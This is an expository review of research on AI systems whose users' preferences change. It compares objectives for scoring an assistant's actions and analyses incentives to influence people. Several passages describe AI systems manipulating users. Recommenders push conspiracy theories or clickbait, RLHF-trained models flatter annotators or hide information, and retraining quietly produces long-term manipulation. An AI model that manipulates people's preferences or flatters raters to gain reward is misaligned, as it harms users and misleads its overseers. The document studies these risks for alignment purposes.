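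The number of changes depends on how the modeller describes the state. Suppose the tea drinker takes sugar 80% of the time until the end of February and 20% of the time from March. In a model with only one state, her preference for sugar goes from 1.39 to −1.39 (the logarithms of 4 and ¼), so her reward function must have changed at least once. If the state also records which kind of tea she is used to, one fixed reward function explains her choices in both periods. Shehab and colleagues prefer few changes because of Occam's razor and because the result is easy to interpret. These are sensible reasons for choosing a model, but they don't establish that the person's wants stayed the same between the changes.

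Krishnamurthy considers an observer who watches another agent learn and sees the points the agent tries, along with noisy measurements of the slope of its reward function at those points. The reward function jumps at random between several possibilities, whatever the agent does. If the jumps are rare compared with the speed at which the observer updates its estimate, the problem is close to one with a fixed reward. If the two speeds are similar, the estimate follows the jumps. If the jumps are much faster, the observer recovers only an average of the reward functions, weighted by the share of time each is in force.

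Such an average may not represent anyone's view. If Bob spent half his time in each condition, doing nothing would average −45 and showing him conspiracy theories would average 0. An observer would conclude that he mildly prefers conspiracy theories, although he always either detests or loves them.

Tracking also leaves out evaluations that the argument needs. Feedback about each step usually comes from the person as they are at that step, so it contains the scores R_θ only for the θ they have at the time. It doesn't show how natural Bob would rate a video that he watches as a conspiracy theorist. To learn that, someone has to ask him before he changes, as Alice's assistant heard her wishes before she changed her mind.

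### The best case for a fixed reward

A defender can accept all of these results and still hold that a true reward function exists. Cao and colleagues' theorem applies to people who never change, and nobody concludes that such people have no best policy. The theorem shows only that behaviour in a single setting is not enough to find their rewards. This defence is correct, because the results count against the claim that observation will identify the true reward function but do not bear on whether one exists. For a designer, that may make little difference. If the true reward function is out of reach, the designer still has to decide how to use several learned reward functions that disagree.

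The defender could also accept real-time scoring and argue that, if Bob's numbers are correct, a few unpleasant moments followed by years of enjoyment are better for him, and that discomfort at this conclusion is a prejudice against conspiracy theorists. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes both that a person's good is a sum over moments and that scores from different selves are comparable. They add that the selves could exaggerate. Natural Bob could report a larger penalty to prevent the influence, influenced Bob could answer with a larger reward, and neither would have a reason to stop. But exaggeration is a problem for collecting scores, and the defender assumes that the scores are accurate, so the disagreement is about whether accurate scores of this kind exist.

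A more promising defence is to ask people about whole trajectories instead of single steps. Someone might say they would accept a year of hard training for ten years of good health, and their answer would supply part of U directly. This works as long as the person gives the same answer before, during and after the training. If the answers differ, the original problem returns, but for rankings of whole lives instead of scores for steps. People's views about their lives as a whole may well be steadier than their views about particular steps, in which case the argument would apply to fewer real cases than the examples suggest.

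### Two stories with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues use another example to argue that no general scoring rule can be right for every case. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired or makes her tired again. She doesn't want to be nudged when she is tired, but once energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired and would object.

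The model gives Diana exactly Bob's rewards. Tired Diana scores the actions as natural Bob does, and energised Diana scores them as influenced Bob does, so the two DR-MDPs are identical except for the names. Yet many people would side with natural Bob against the conspiracy theories and with energised Diana in favour of exercise. A rule that depends only on the rewards and transitions cannot do both. Scoring by the starting θ protects Bob from the conspiracy theories but also leaves Diana inactive. If there are at least three steps, real-time scoring gets Diana to exercise but also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

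The example requires opposite intuitions about the two stories, but Carroll and colleagues are unsure about Diana. For the sake of argument, they assume the trainer should nudge her. In their table of verdicts, they mark leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess, because it may be paternalistic. Someone who thinks the trainer should respect her wishes while she is tired can apply the same rule to both stories.

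Another natural objection is that the model omits a relevant fact. Perhaps the conspiracy theories work by giving Bob false beliefs, while exercise does not deceive Diana. Perhaps Diana installed the trainer because she wanted to be nudged. If the state included such facts, the two models would no longer be identical, and a rule could treat them differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, but they answer that nobody could list every relevant fact in advance for an assistant that deals with hobbies, politics and travel.

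The rejoinder refutes the claim that the two cases are alike in every way that matters. But a fact in the state affects the best policy only if the scoring rule gives it weight. Suppose the modeller adds a label for whether Diana asked for nudges and leaves the rewards unchanged. Under real-time scoring, the trainer will nudge her over three steps whether she asked or not, and under scoring by the starting θ, it will leave her alone in both cases. For her request to make a difference, someone has to decide that it counts, and must also decide whether it still counts on an evening when she tells the trainer to stop.

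## Choosing one standpoint: eight objectives compared

Whether Diana's request still counts depends on which of her reward functions should score the trainer's actions. Carroll and colleagues compare eight general rules for making this choice, which they call objectives, and none of them works well in every case. Most of the objectives add up one score per step, from the first step (t = 0) to the last (t = H − 1), and differ in which θ they use to compute the scores.

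### The current, final and initial selves

The real-time reward objective adds up R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the score the current self gives at each step. The intuition is that only the current self lives through the moment, so only its evaluation should matter. The objective protects people whom influence would make miserable, because their misery lowers the total. But a system following it still turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist if there are at least three steps. The objective can also favour a plan that every reward function ranks below doing nothing, as in the daily pill example.

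The final reward objective lets the last self score everything:

Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where θ_H is the reward parameter after the last step. People often refine their judgements over time, so there is some reason to trust hindsight. Someone who clicks on an enticing headline and then regrets it would score it badly, so a system with this objective avoids clickbait. But the system can also influence who the final self will be. Even if there is only one step, the best plan is to show Bob conspiracy theories, because the Bob who comes out of that step scores it. Real-time scoring at least counts natural Bob's objection to the first step.

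Carroll and colleagues point to a similar debate about nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objects that a nudge could pass this test by manipulating people's preferences, and suggests that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it happens. Showing Bob conspiracy theories would pass Paul and Sunstein's test but fail Pettigrew's.

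The initial reward objective adds up R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), so it scores every step with the person's initial reward function. This protects Bob if he starts in his natural condition. But in general, the system can still have a reason to change the person, even though it gets no credit for satisfying the new reward function.

### The writer's curse

Carroll and colleagues show why with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike it, and each step of that life will score −10.

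The other details here are illustrative. While Derek is ambitious, he scores each step as a poet at 10, and a step without poetry scores 0 from either standpoint. Encouragement makes him a poet from the next step on. If the assistant stops encouraging him, he gives up poetry and his ambition returns. Over five steps, the totals are:

| Plan | Real-time | Initial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
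| Encourage throughout | −40 | 40 | −40 |
| Encourage four times, then do nothing | −40 | 40 | 40 |

Under the initial objective, the assistant should make Derek a poet. His new aversion adds nothing to the initial total, but the assistant can't give him a poet's life without causing it. His unhappiness doesn't lower the total either, which would still be 40 if each step as an unhappy poet scored −1,000 instead of −10. The initial objective can therefore lead to arbitrarily bad results by the real-time standard.

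The best plan under the final objective is even stranger. It keeps Derek unhappy for four steps, then stops encouraging him at the last one so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of the whole plan.

A system with the real-time objective leaves Derek alone, which Carroll and colleagues consider the desirable outcome. This makes sense if the scores measure happiness. But someone can reasonably care more about writing poems than about being happy, and leaving Derek alone would be harder to defend if he had said in advance that he accepted being less happy.

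Parfit discussed two theories of rational choice that conflict in cases like this. Under the present-aim theory, people should be guided by their present aims, with no special weight for the aims they will have later. Under the self-interest theory, they should choose whatever makes their life as a whole go best, even when their present aims favour something else. Derek's present aims favour poetry, but his long-run interest counts against it if happiness is what matters.

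Carroll and colleagues describe the initial objective as broadly equivalent to the present-aim theory, though perhaps only if the system keeps replanning. The qualification matters because θ₀ stays fixed, whereas a person's present aims change. An assistant that followed Derek's current aims at every step would encourage him while he was ambitious, stop when he was unhappy, and start again when his ambition returned. Over five steps, he would be a poet only in the second and fourth. This would frustrate his ambition half the time and still make him unhappy for two steps.

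### Lock-in

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward function. Under the initial objective, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, because his starting reward function favours them. If he returns to his natural condition and asks the system to stop, it will ignore the request and turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, because the system preserves the starting reward function against later changes of mind. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", the concern that advanced AI could fix a whole society's values in place.

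Relearning Bob's reward function every few months would not necessarily solve the problem. If the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist until the next round of questions, he will ask for more of the same.

A system can also cause lock-in by preventing new experiences. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the video game Overcooked in which a robot and a human player make soup together. The player gets a bonus of θ for putting an onion in a pot and 1 − θ for delivering a plate of soup. They come to enjoy whichever task they do, because each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0.

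Suppose the player starts at θ = 0 and enjoys only the plates. Handling one onion would raise θ to ½, and the player might then spend more time on onions, which are worth nothing under θ₀. A robot with the initial objective therefore has a reason to block the player's way to the onions, even when using an onion would raise the score. A robot with the real-time objective has a reason to steer the player toward onions, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who enjoys onions can collect a bonus of 3 per soup instead of 1. This robot may block the plates until the player starts handling onions.

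### What would have happened anyway

The natural shifts objective tries to avoid lock-in by letting people change as they would have without the system. It scores each step by

Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

and adds up the results. Here, π_noop is the inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. Each step's score is an average over the person's possible reward functions, weighted by how likely each would have been at that time under inaction.

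Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose user initially endorses his unhealthy thought patterns. Under the initial objective, the chatbot encourages these patterns even if he would have come to question them later. Suppose he scores encouragement at 5 before he starts to question them and −5 afterwards. If there is a 70% chance that he would have started questioning them on his own by the sixth session, encouragement in that session scores 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 5 = −2. Not encouraging him scores 0, so the chatbot stops.

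However, this objective gives the chatbot no reason to help someone who would never have questioned those thoughts on their own. It also fails Derek. Without the assistant he would have kept his ambition, so his natural reward function at every step is the one he started with, and the system still makes him a poet.

The constrained real-time objective rules out influence directly. It maximises the real-time total, but only over policies that satisfy

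P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop).

In other words, every possible sequence of reward functions must be exactly as likely as it would have been if the system had done nothing. This protects both Bob and Derek. It also allows help that doesn't influence what the person wants. For example, if a traveller cares about speed until she retires and about comfort afterwards, an assistant can book fast trains for her before she retires and comfortable ones after, as long as the bookings don't affect her preferences.

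The constraint is far too strict for a tutor. Since θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as tastes, teaching someone almost anything could change it. Even a weather forecast could violate the constraint if it affected how someone felt about a planned picnic. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

### One step at a time

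The myopic objective makes the system choose the action with the highest expected value of

R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

at each step, ignoring everything that comes later. A system that doesn't look ahead can't plan to change people so that they will be easier to please. It leaves natural Bob alone, because influencing him costs points at once. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him that way, and it will use any influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait.

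A myopic system also performs badly at ordinary tasks. When its battery is low, the recycling robot earns a reward of 1 by waiting and nothing by recharging, so a myopic robot would keep waiting for cans and never recharge.

### A privileged self

The privileged reward objective scores every step by a single chosen reward function:

Σ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The idea is that if one reward function is correct, it should score everything. If θ* is natural Bob's reward function, the system leaves him alone, and if it is influenced Bob's, the system shows him conspiracy theories. The result therefore depends on the designer's choice of θ*. As with the initial objective, the system may also move the person away from the privileged reward function. Privileging Derek's ambition would make him a poet, which would cause him to lose that ambition.

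θ* can be a reward function that the person will never have. According to ideal observer theory, one should evaluate things as an ideal observer would. The philosopher Roderick Firth (1952) required this observer to be omniscient and "omnipercipient", roughly able to imagine everything vividly at once. Richard Brandt (1959) described someone fully informed, imaginative, impartial, calm and otherwise normal. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) asks instead what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues treat both approaches as versions of the privileged objective.

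An impartial observer may have no opinion on which music Bob should listen to, because the answer depends on his tastes. An extrapolated Bob could have tastes, but someone would have to decide which of Bob's traits to keep. Natural Bob may wish he were less gullible, while influenced Bob may wish he were more willing to doubt official accounts. Extrapolating from each could lead to different ideals, so the assistant would still need a way to choose between the two standpoints.

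Even a nearly correct θ* might not be good enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an assistant that sees someone choose vegetables over ice cream. She might like vegetables for their own sake or want something they lead to. In the paper's simple constructed example, a slight confusion between these two kinds of goal produces a policy that performs very badly under the person's true reward function. The example doesn't show how common such failures are.

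### Agreement between all the selves

The eighth objective, Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD), does not choose one self to do the scoring. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when θ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

ParetoUD accepts any policy that meets two conditions. The policy must be unambiguously desirable, which means that no reachable reward function rates it below inaction. It must also be Pareto efficient, which means that no other unambiguously desirable policy is at least as good from every standpoint and better from some.

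Each of the other seven objectives can recommend a policy that leaves one of the person's selves worse off than if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to prevent this. It also avoids assuming intertemporal comparability, because it compares each self's scores only with other scores from the same self. Multiplying all of natural Bob's rewards by ten, for example, would not change which policies it accepts.

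Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, is a case in which ParetoUD recommends acting. Carroll and colleagues give only rankings, so these numbers are illustrative:

| Standpoint | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Cook | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Teacher | 0 | 3 | 8 |

There is only one step. Both careers score above 0 from all three standpoints, so encouraging either is unambiguously desirable. Neither career beats the other from every standpoint, so both are Pareto efficient, and ParetoUD doesn't determine which to encourage. Carroll and colleagues leave open how to choose fairly between policies that satisfy ParetoUD.

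In many other cases, only inaction passes. If inaction is the single best policy from even one reachable standpoint, every other policy is worse from that standpoint and fails. The conspiracy theories fail by natural Bob's scores, and the nudges fail by tired Diana's. A system that can change people in many ways needs a policy that is no worse than inaction from each of many standpoints.

Some of these vetoes are hard to justify. Suppose the system could also offer Bob a course on judging evidence. Natural Bob scores the course at 20 and doing nothing at 10, but influenced Bob scores them at −150 and −100. ParetoUD therefore rules out the course, even if influenced Bob never exists. If the system could not turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, ParetoUD would allow the course. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action passes, designers may need to reconsider whether to build the system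 at all. In this example, it would make more sense to remove the system's ability to show conspiracy theories.

ParetoUD can also be too permissive. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than he wants to. At first he wants two units, drinks one, and scores each day at −1. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three or four. With a target of three, he drinks the two units he originally wanted, but his anxiety and his shortfall from the new target lower his score to −5 a day. Each of Charlie's possible selves prefers drinking two units to drinking one, since from a fixed standpoint the anxiety is the same either way. Making him anxious therefore satisfies ParetoUD, even though he is worse off every day by his own evaluation at the time.

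### The recommendations side by side

The table shows what each objective recommends in four of the examples. The words in brackets are value judgements by Carroll and colleagues, who warn that readers may disagree. "Good" stands for desirable, "fair" for roughly acceptable, "bad" for undesirable and "unclear" for hard to assess. Bob starts in his natural condition and Diana starts tired. Their real-time entries assume at least three steps.

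| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | show theories (bad) | do nothing (good) | nudge (unclear) | do nothing (fair) |
| Final | show theories (bad) | encourage until the last step (bad) | nudge (unclear) | do nothing (fair) |
| Initial | do nothing (good) | encourage (bad) | do nothing (fair) | raise target to 3 (unclear) |
| Natural shifts | do nothing (good) | encourage (bad) | do nothing (fair) | raise target to 3 (unclear) |
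| Constrained real-time | do nothing (good) | do nothing (good) | do nothing (fair) | do nothing (fair) |
| Myopic | do nothing (good) | encourage (bad) | do nothing (fair) | raise target to 4 (bad) |
| Privileged, starting self | do nothing (good) | encourage (bad) | do nothing (fair) | raise target to 3 (unclear) |
| ParetoUD | do nothing (good) | do nothing (good) | do nothing (fair) | raise target to 3 (unclear) |

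When several policies tie, Carroll and colleagues list the one that looks least desirable, which makes the myopic objective look worse in Derek's case. With the illustrative rewards above, encouragement changes nothing until the next step, so a myopic assistant would be indifferent between encouraging him and leaving him alone.

In all four examples, no policy gets a better mark than doing nothing, so a system that never acted would appear to be the safest choice. The table is a limited guide to how useful each objective would be, because the examples test whether a system avoids unwanted influence and none includes a person who clearly needs help. Taylor clearly needs help, and the constrained real-time objective, which has the best marks in the table, would leave Taylor stuck.

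All eight objectives also assume that the scores people give are the right basis for evaluating a system. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenge the broader assumption that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI systems should aim to satisfy those preferences. In Bob's case, many people would object to the conspiracy theories because they are false, whatever score any version of Bob gives them. Under these objectives, falsehood can count against the theories only if some θ already gives it weight.

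### Which objective a training method resembles

Developers rarely choose one of these objectives explicitly, but how they collect feedback can amount to a choice. Some recommender systems use reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement, such as clicks. Each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, so maximising the total resembles the real-time objective. But as of 2024, most deployed recommenders chose each item for its immediate effect on engagement, which is closer to the myopic objective.

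A recommender that appears myopic may in effect learn to plan ahead. In 2016, YouTube chose each video partly by predicting how long the user would keep watching during that session. Suppose a company deploys such a system, records what users do, retrains the predictions and repeats. Each round improves the system's choices given how it behaved in the previous round. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this process leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning on the longer-term measure.

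Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard version, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The objective that this resembles depends on what one counts as a step and when people give their feedback:

| Training method | One step | Closest objective |
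|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | a token (a word or part of a word) | final |
| Standard RLHF | a whole reply | myopic |
| Whole conversations, rated after each reply | a whole reply | real-time |
| Whole conversations, rated at the end | a whole reply | final |
| Whole conversations, scored by a reward model learned beforehand | a whole reply | initial |

The first two rows describe the same training. If each token is a step, the answer can gradually change the rater's mind before the rater judges it at the end. If each reply is a step, training optimizes only the next reply. Yet the final and myopic objectives favour opposite behaviours for natural Bob. The comparison is useful for spotting possible incentives, but we can't use it to predict which of the two behaviours a model will show.

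Carroll and colleagues also rely on three idealised assumptions to match training methods to objectives. The state must contain enough information to reveal the rater's θ. States and reward parameters must change by the same rule for everyone. Training must cover every starting condition the system will meet in use. Under these assumptions, a reward model that ignores θ can still learn the right score for each person's condition.

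In practice, feedback usually comes from many people in different conditions that the data does not identify, so the resulting reward model mixes their evaluations. Carroll and colleagues compare this to a privileged objective whose θ* may not belong to anyone. They regard their matches between objectives and current training as favourable interpretations, since an accidental mixture is unlikely to weigh people's conflicting standpoints correctly.

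Learning rewards from comparisons also requires a preference model, an assumption about how people's choices depend on their rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines three such models. Under the partial return model, people compare the rewards earned within two clips of behaviour. Under the regret model, they compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Under the third model, they compare the change in expected return, which also accounts for where each clip leaves the agent. Suppose one clip shows a robot collecting three cans and running down its battery, and another shows it collecting one can and reaching its charger. A rater who counts only the cans would choose the first, but one who thinks about what comes next might choose the second. If the developer assumes the wrong preference model, the reward model could misrepresent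 what the rater wants even if the rater's θ never changes.

Another mismatch arises when the rater is not the user. In standard RLHF, paid annotators often judge answers intended for other people. Training then rewards the language model for influencing the annotators, for instance by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Users may later encounter the same behaviour, although they were not asked to rate it.

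## When it pays to change the reward function

Flattery can raise a language model's reward without changing what the annotator wants. A system can also get more reward by changing the person's reward function. For instance, an assistant that turns a user into a conspiracy theorist gets higher scores from that user afterwards. Whether this increases the system's total reward depends largely on how far ahead it plans, and a longer horizon can either strengthen or weaken the incentive to influence the person.

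### What counts as influence

Carroll and colleagues measure a policy's influence by comparing it with the inaction policy, π_noop. The natural reward evolution is the probability of each possible sequence of reward parameters under π_noop, P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop). A policy influences the reward function if it changes any of those probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if all of its optimal policies influence the reward function.

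Influence covers more than changing someone's mind. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist but would return to his natural condition if left alone, a system that keeps him as he is also influences him. A system that is indifferent between influencing someone and leaving them alone has no influence incentive, although it may well influence them in practice.

The sequence in the definition ends at θ_H₋₁, so it misses any change caused by the last action. With a horizon of one step, nothing could count as influence, yet Carroll and colleagues treat a single piece of clickbait as influence. Adding θ_H to the sequence fixes this.

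Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define a different notion, the instrumental control incentive, which leaves out side effects. They draw a decision problem as a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. In one of their examples, a recommender chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions both affect clicks. The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions if, under every optimal policy,

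E[U_O(d)] ≠ E[U]

for some alternative choice d. U is the number of clicks. U_O(d) is the number of clicks if the user saw the posts the recommender actually chose, but had the opinions that the posts in d would have produced.

Suppose political posts anger the user and get a click 60% of the time, while apolitical posts leave the user calm and get a click 50% of the time. The recommender should choose political posts. If a calm user would click on a political post only 40% of the time, the anger contributes 20 percentage points, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinions. If a calm user would also click on it 60% of the time, there is no such incentive. The recommender would still choose political posts, but the user's anger would only be a side effect. Carroll and colleagues would count an influence incentive in both cases, because every optimal policy changes the user.

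A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that the same kind of path is necessary for an agent to cause an outcome intentionally. Designers can therefore remove the incentive by cutting the chain. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of for real clicks. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions.

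Removing the effect of a person's later preferences on the score does not always protect the person. Under the initial reward objective, Derek's later dislike of poetry does not affect the score, so his assistant has no instrumental control incentive on it. But every best plan still makes him a poet, which causes the dislike. Carroll and colleagues include side effects for this reason. Including them seems right for predicting what will happen to Derek, while the causal notion is more useful for finding which part of a design to change.

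Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence does not cover every instrumental control incentive, although they call it broader. Suppose anger reduced clicks, so the recommender chose apolitical posts. The user's calm would then affect clicks, which is enough for an instrumental control incentive. But if the user would have been just as calm without the recommender, the recommender would not have influenced the user in Carroll and colleagues' sense.

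### What doing nothing means

Many systems have no obvious way of doing nothing. A news feed, for example, has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

The choice of comparison can determine whether a system counts as influencing anyone. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor. Suppose a pupil's interest in mathematics would fall from 5 to 3 without a tutor and rise to 7 with either a human or an AI tutor. The AI tutor has a large influence compared with no tutor, but none compared with a human tutor.

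The natural course of events may also be a poor baseline. Without one video app, Bob might spend his evenings on another that shows him the same conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path reflects addiction, discrimination or violence. Carroll and colleagues respond that designers should be especially cautious when inaction is hard to define. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't tell the designer of a news feed which baseline to use.

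### Why a long horizon favours influence

Carroll and colleagues prove that a system can score higher on the real-time reward objective by influencing the person if the horizon is long enough and the person's scores after the change are high enough. The theorem applies to models with finitely many states, no randomness and two reward functions. The person starts with one reward function and switches permanently to the other only when the system takes a particular action in a particular state that it can reach.

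The average reward of a policy is its real-time total over h steps divided by h, in the limit as h grows. Suppose some policy has a higher average reward after the change than any policy can have without it. Then, for every sufficiently long horizon, all optimal policies make the change. The proof has four steps:

1. Take a policy that does well after the change. Build a new policy that goes to the switching state by the shortest route, makes the change, and then follows the good policy.
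2. In a finite model without randomness, a fixed policy eventually repeats a cycle, so its average reward exists.
3. The steps before the change contribute a fixed amount to the total. Divided by h, this amount shrinks to zero, so the new policy's average equals the average after the change.
4. The new policy's average is therefore more than some positive ε above that of any policy that never makes the change. Once h is large enough, its total lead is more than εh, and no policy without the change can be optimal.

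The last step in the paper assumes finitely many policies to beat, which is true only if policies don't depend on time. The argument is easy to extend to policies that do, because any long path through a finite model consists of repeated cycles plus a leftover stretch of limited length. A policy that varies with time can therefore beat the best average by at most a fixed total amount, which the growing lead eventually exceeds.

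Bob's model is not strictly covered, because he can return to his natural condition, but the arithmetic is similar. Each step after the first gains 90 points over inaction, so even if the first showing lost a million points, influence would still produce a higher total than inaction after about 11,000 steps. A stronger objection from the original person therefore only delays the point at which the system should override it.

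The conclusion depends on how the designer adds up rewards. If natural Bob's scores were ten times as large, the averages with and without influence would both be 100, and the theorem's condition would fail. Discounting can also prevent influence. With a discount factor γ and no last step, showing Bob conspiracy theories throughout yields a total of −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ), and doing nothing yields 10/(1 − γ). Influence yields more reward only if γ is above 0.55.

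### Influence that pays only for a while

The gains from influence may not last. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, the system chooses between inaction and influence at the start and has to stick to its choice. Inaction gives a reward of 1 at every step. Influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps, and then the person's reward function changes. After that, influence gives 11 − s, where s is the number of steps already taken, so the rewards are 9, 8, 7 and so on. A hobby might follow this pattern if the first two sessions are miserable and it then becomes delightful before slowly growing dull.

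For a horizon H of at least two steps, influence earns

−20 + Σ (11 − s) = −½H² + 11½H − 41,

where s runs from 2 to H − 1. Inaction earns H.

| Horizon | Influence | Inaction | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 | inaction |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | inaction |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | influence |
| 10 | 24 | 10 | influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | inaction |

Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15. A shorter horizon leaves too little time to recover the initial loss, and a longer one includes too many dull sessions. One of the paper's tables gives the reward as 10 − s, which would make influence strictly better only for horizons from 7 to 12. The theorem does not apply here, because the rewards keep falling after the change and the model needs a new state for every step.

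The best choice can keep switching as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence earns 1 at every step, while inaction earns a tiny amount at the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence is better for every odd horizon and inaction for every even one. Such cases are probably rare in practice, but they show that neither longer nor shorter horizons are always safer.

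### Clickbait

Clickbait is a form of influence that raises reward immediately but lowers it by more later. Carroll and colleagues describe readers who find it enticing, click, and then become disillusioned with the whole service. Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting reader scores an ordinary article at 6 and clickbait at 10. Clickbait makes the reader disillusioned, which lowers those scores to 1 and 0. Reading an ordinary article restores the reader's trust.

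A system that looks only one step ahead shows clickbait whenever the reader trusts it. It therefore alternates between clickbait and articles and earns a total reward of 55 over ten steps, less than the 60 it would earn by showing only articles. A system that plans all ten steps shows nine articles and then one piece of clickbait, for a total of 64. The clickbait doesn't reduce this total because the reader loses trust only after the tenth step.

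In practice, a service usually has no last step, and its system plans again at every step. Suppose the system always looks two steps ahead. Clickbait followed by an article earns 11, while an article followed by clickbait earns 16, so it shows an article. It faces the same choice at each later step, so it keeps showing articles and never shows the clickbait. In this example, planning two steps ahead instead of one is enough to remove the influence.

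YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same change could make a different kind of influence possible. A system that plans only two steps ahead cannot learn a strategy that takes 50 steps to make someone dependent on it. With a longer horizon, encouraging addiction may become worthwhile for the system.

### How retraining extends the horizon

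Designers may also misjudge how far ahead their system effectively plans. For example, a recommender that picks each video by predicted watch time for the whole session can learn a long-term strategy through repeated retraining, because its predictions depend on what it will show later.

In MDP terms, the prediction is an estimate of Q(s, a), the total reward after taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. Retraining on data from the current policy updates this estimate, and choosing the action with the highest Q improves the policy. Repeating these two steps is policy iteration, a standard method for finding the best long-term policy.

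Suppose a system tries to maximise Bob's real-time total over sessions of three steps. At first it almost always does nothing, but it occasionally shows him conspiracy theories at random, which gives the company data on both actions. The accurate predictions in each round are:

| Round | Bob's condition | Steps left | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | natural | 3 | 30 | −190 |
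| 1 | influenced | 2 | −90 | 0 |
| 2 | natural | 3 | 30 | 100 |

In the first round, the prediction for showing natural Bob conspiracy theories is −190, because the old system would stop showing them just when he had come to like them. Once he has changed, however, the prediction is higher if the system continues. The retrained system therefore doesn't show them to natural Bob but keeps showing them to influenced Bob. In the second round, the company collects data from this new system. Converting natural Bob now leads to two steps at 100 each, so the prediction rises to 100, and after the next update the system converts him.

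At each step the system only compares two predictions, and nobody has asked it to plan ahead. The argument holds only if the predictions are accurate, the data cover both actions in both of Bob's conditions, and users' behaviour does not drift for other reasons. Real recommenders also filter and reorder their choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that nobody has yet studied how much they reduce influence in practice.

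### Experiments with simulated users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found in experiments that changing the training method can make a short-sighted learner act far-sightedly. In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its reward by ½ now and raises it by 1 at the next step. The learner's discount factor is zero, so it should never cooperate.

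Ordinary learners almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many populations then learned to cooperate, especially large ones, because learners that had cooperated earlier tended to score better when the selection took place. In a separate test without selection, a Q-learning agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the agent usually repeated its previous action, it tended to be in the better state when it cooperated, so it overestimated the value of cooperating.

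These tests contain no people, so they show a hidden incentive taking effect but not a change in the reward function. Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service with several types of reader. Whenever the service puts a topic at the top of the page, the reader becomes more interested in that topic. Readers become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they don't. The recommender's score depends on how well it predicts clicks.

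Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Readers' reward functions change in this simulation only because the researchers built that effect in, so the experiment is evidence about the training method, not about how easily real readers change.

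The simulation also separates changes in readers' preferences from changes in who stays in the audience. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. A service can raise its average score by driving away the people it cannot please, without changing anyone's preferences. An analyst who looked only at average clicks could mistake this for a change of taste.

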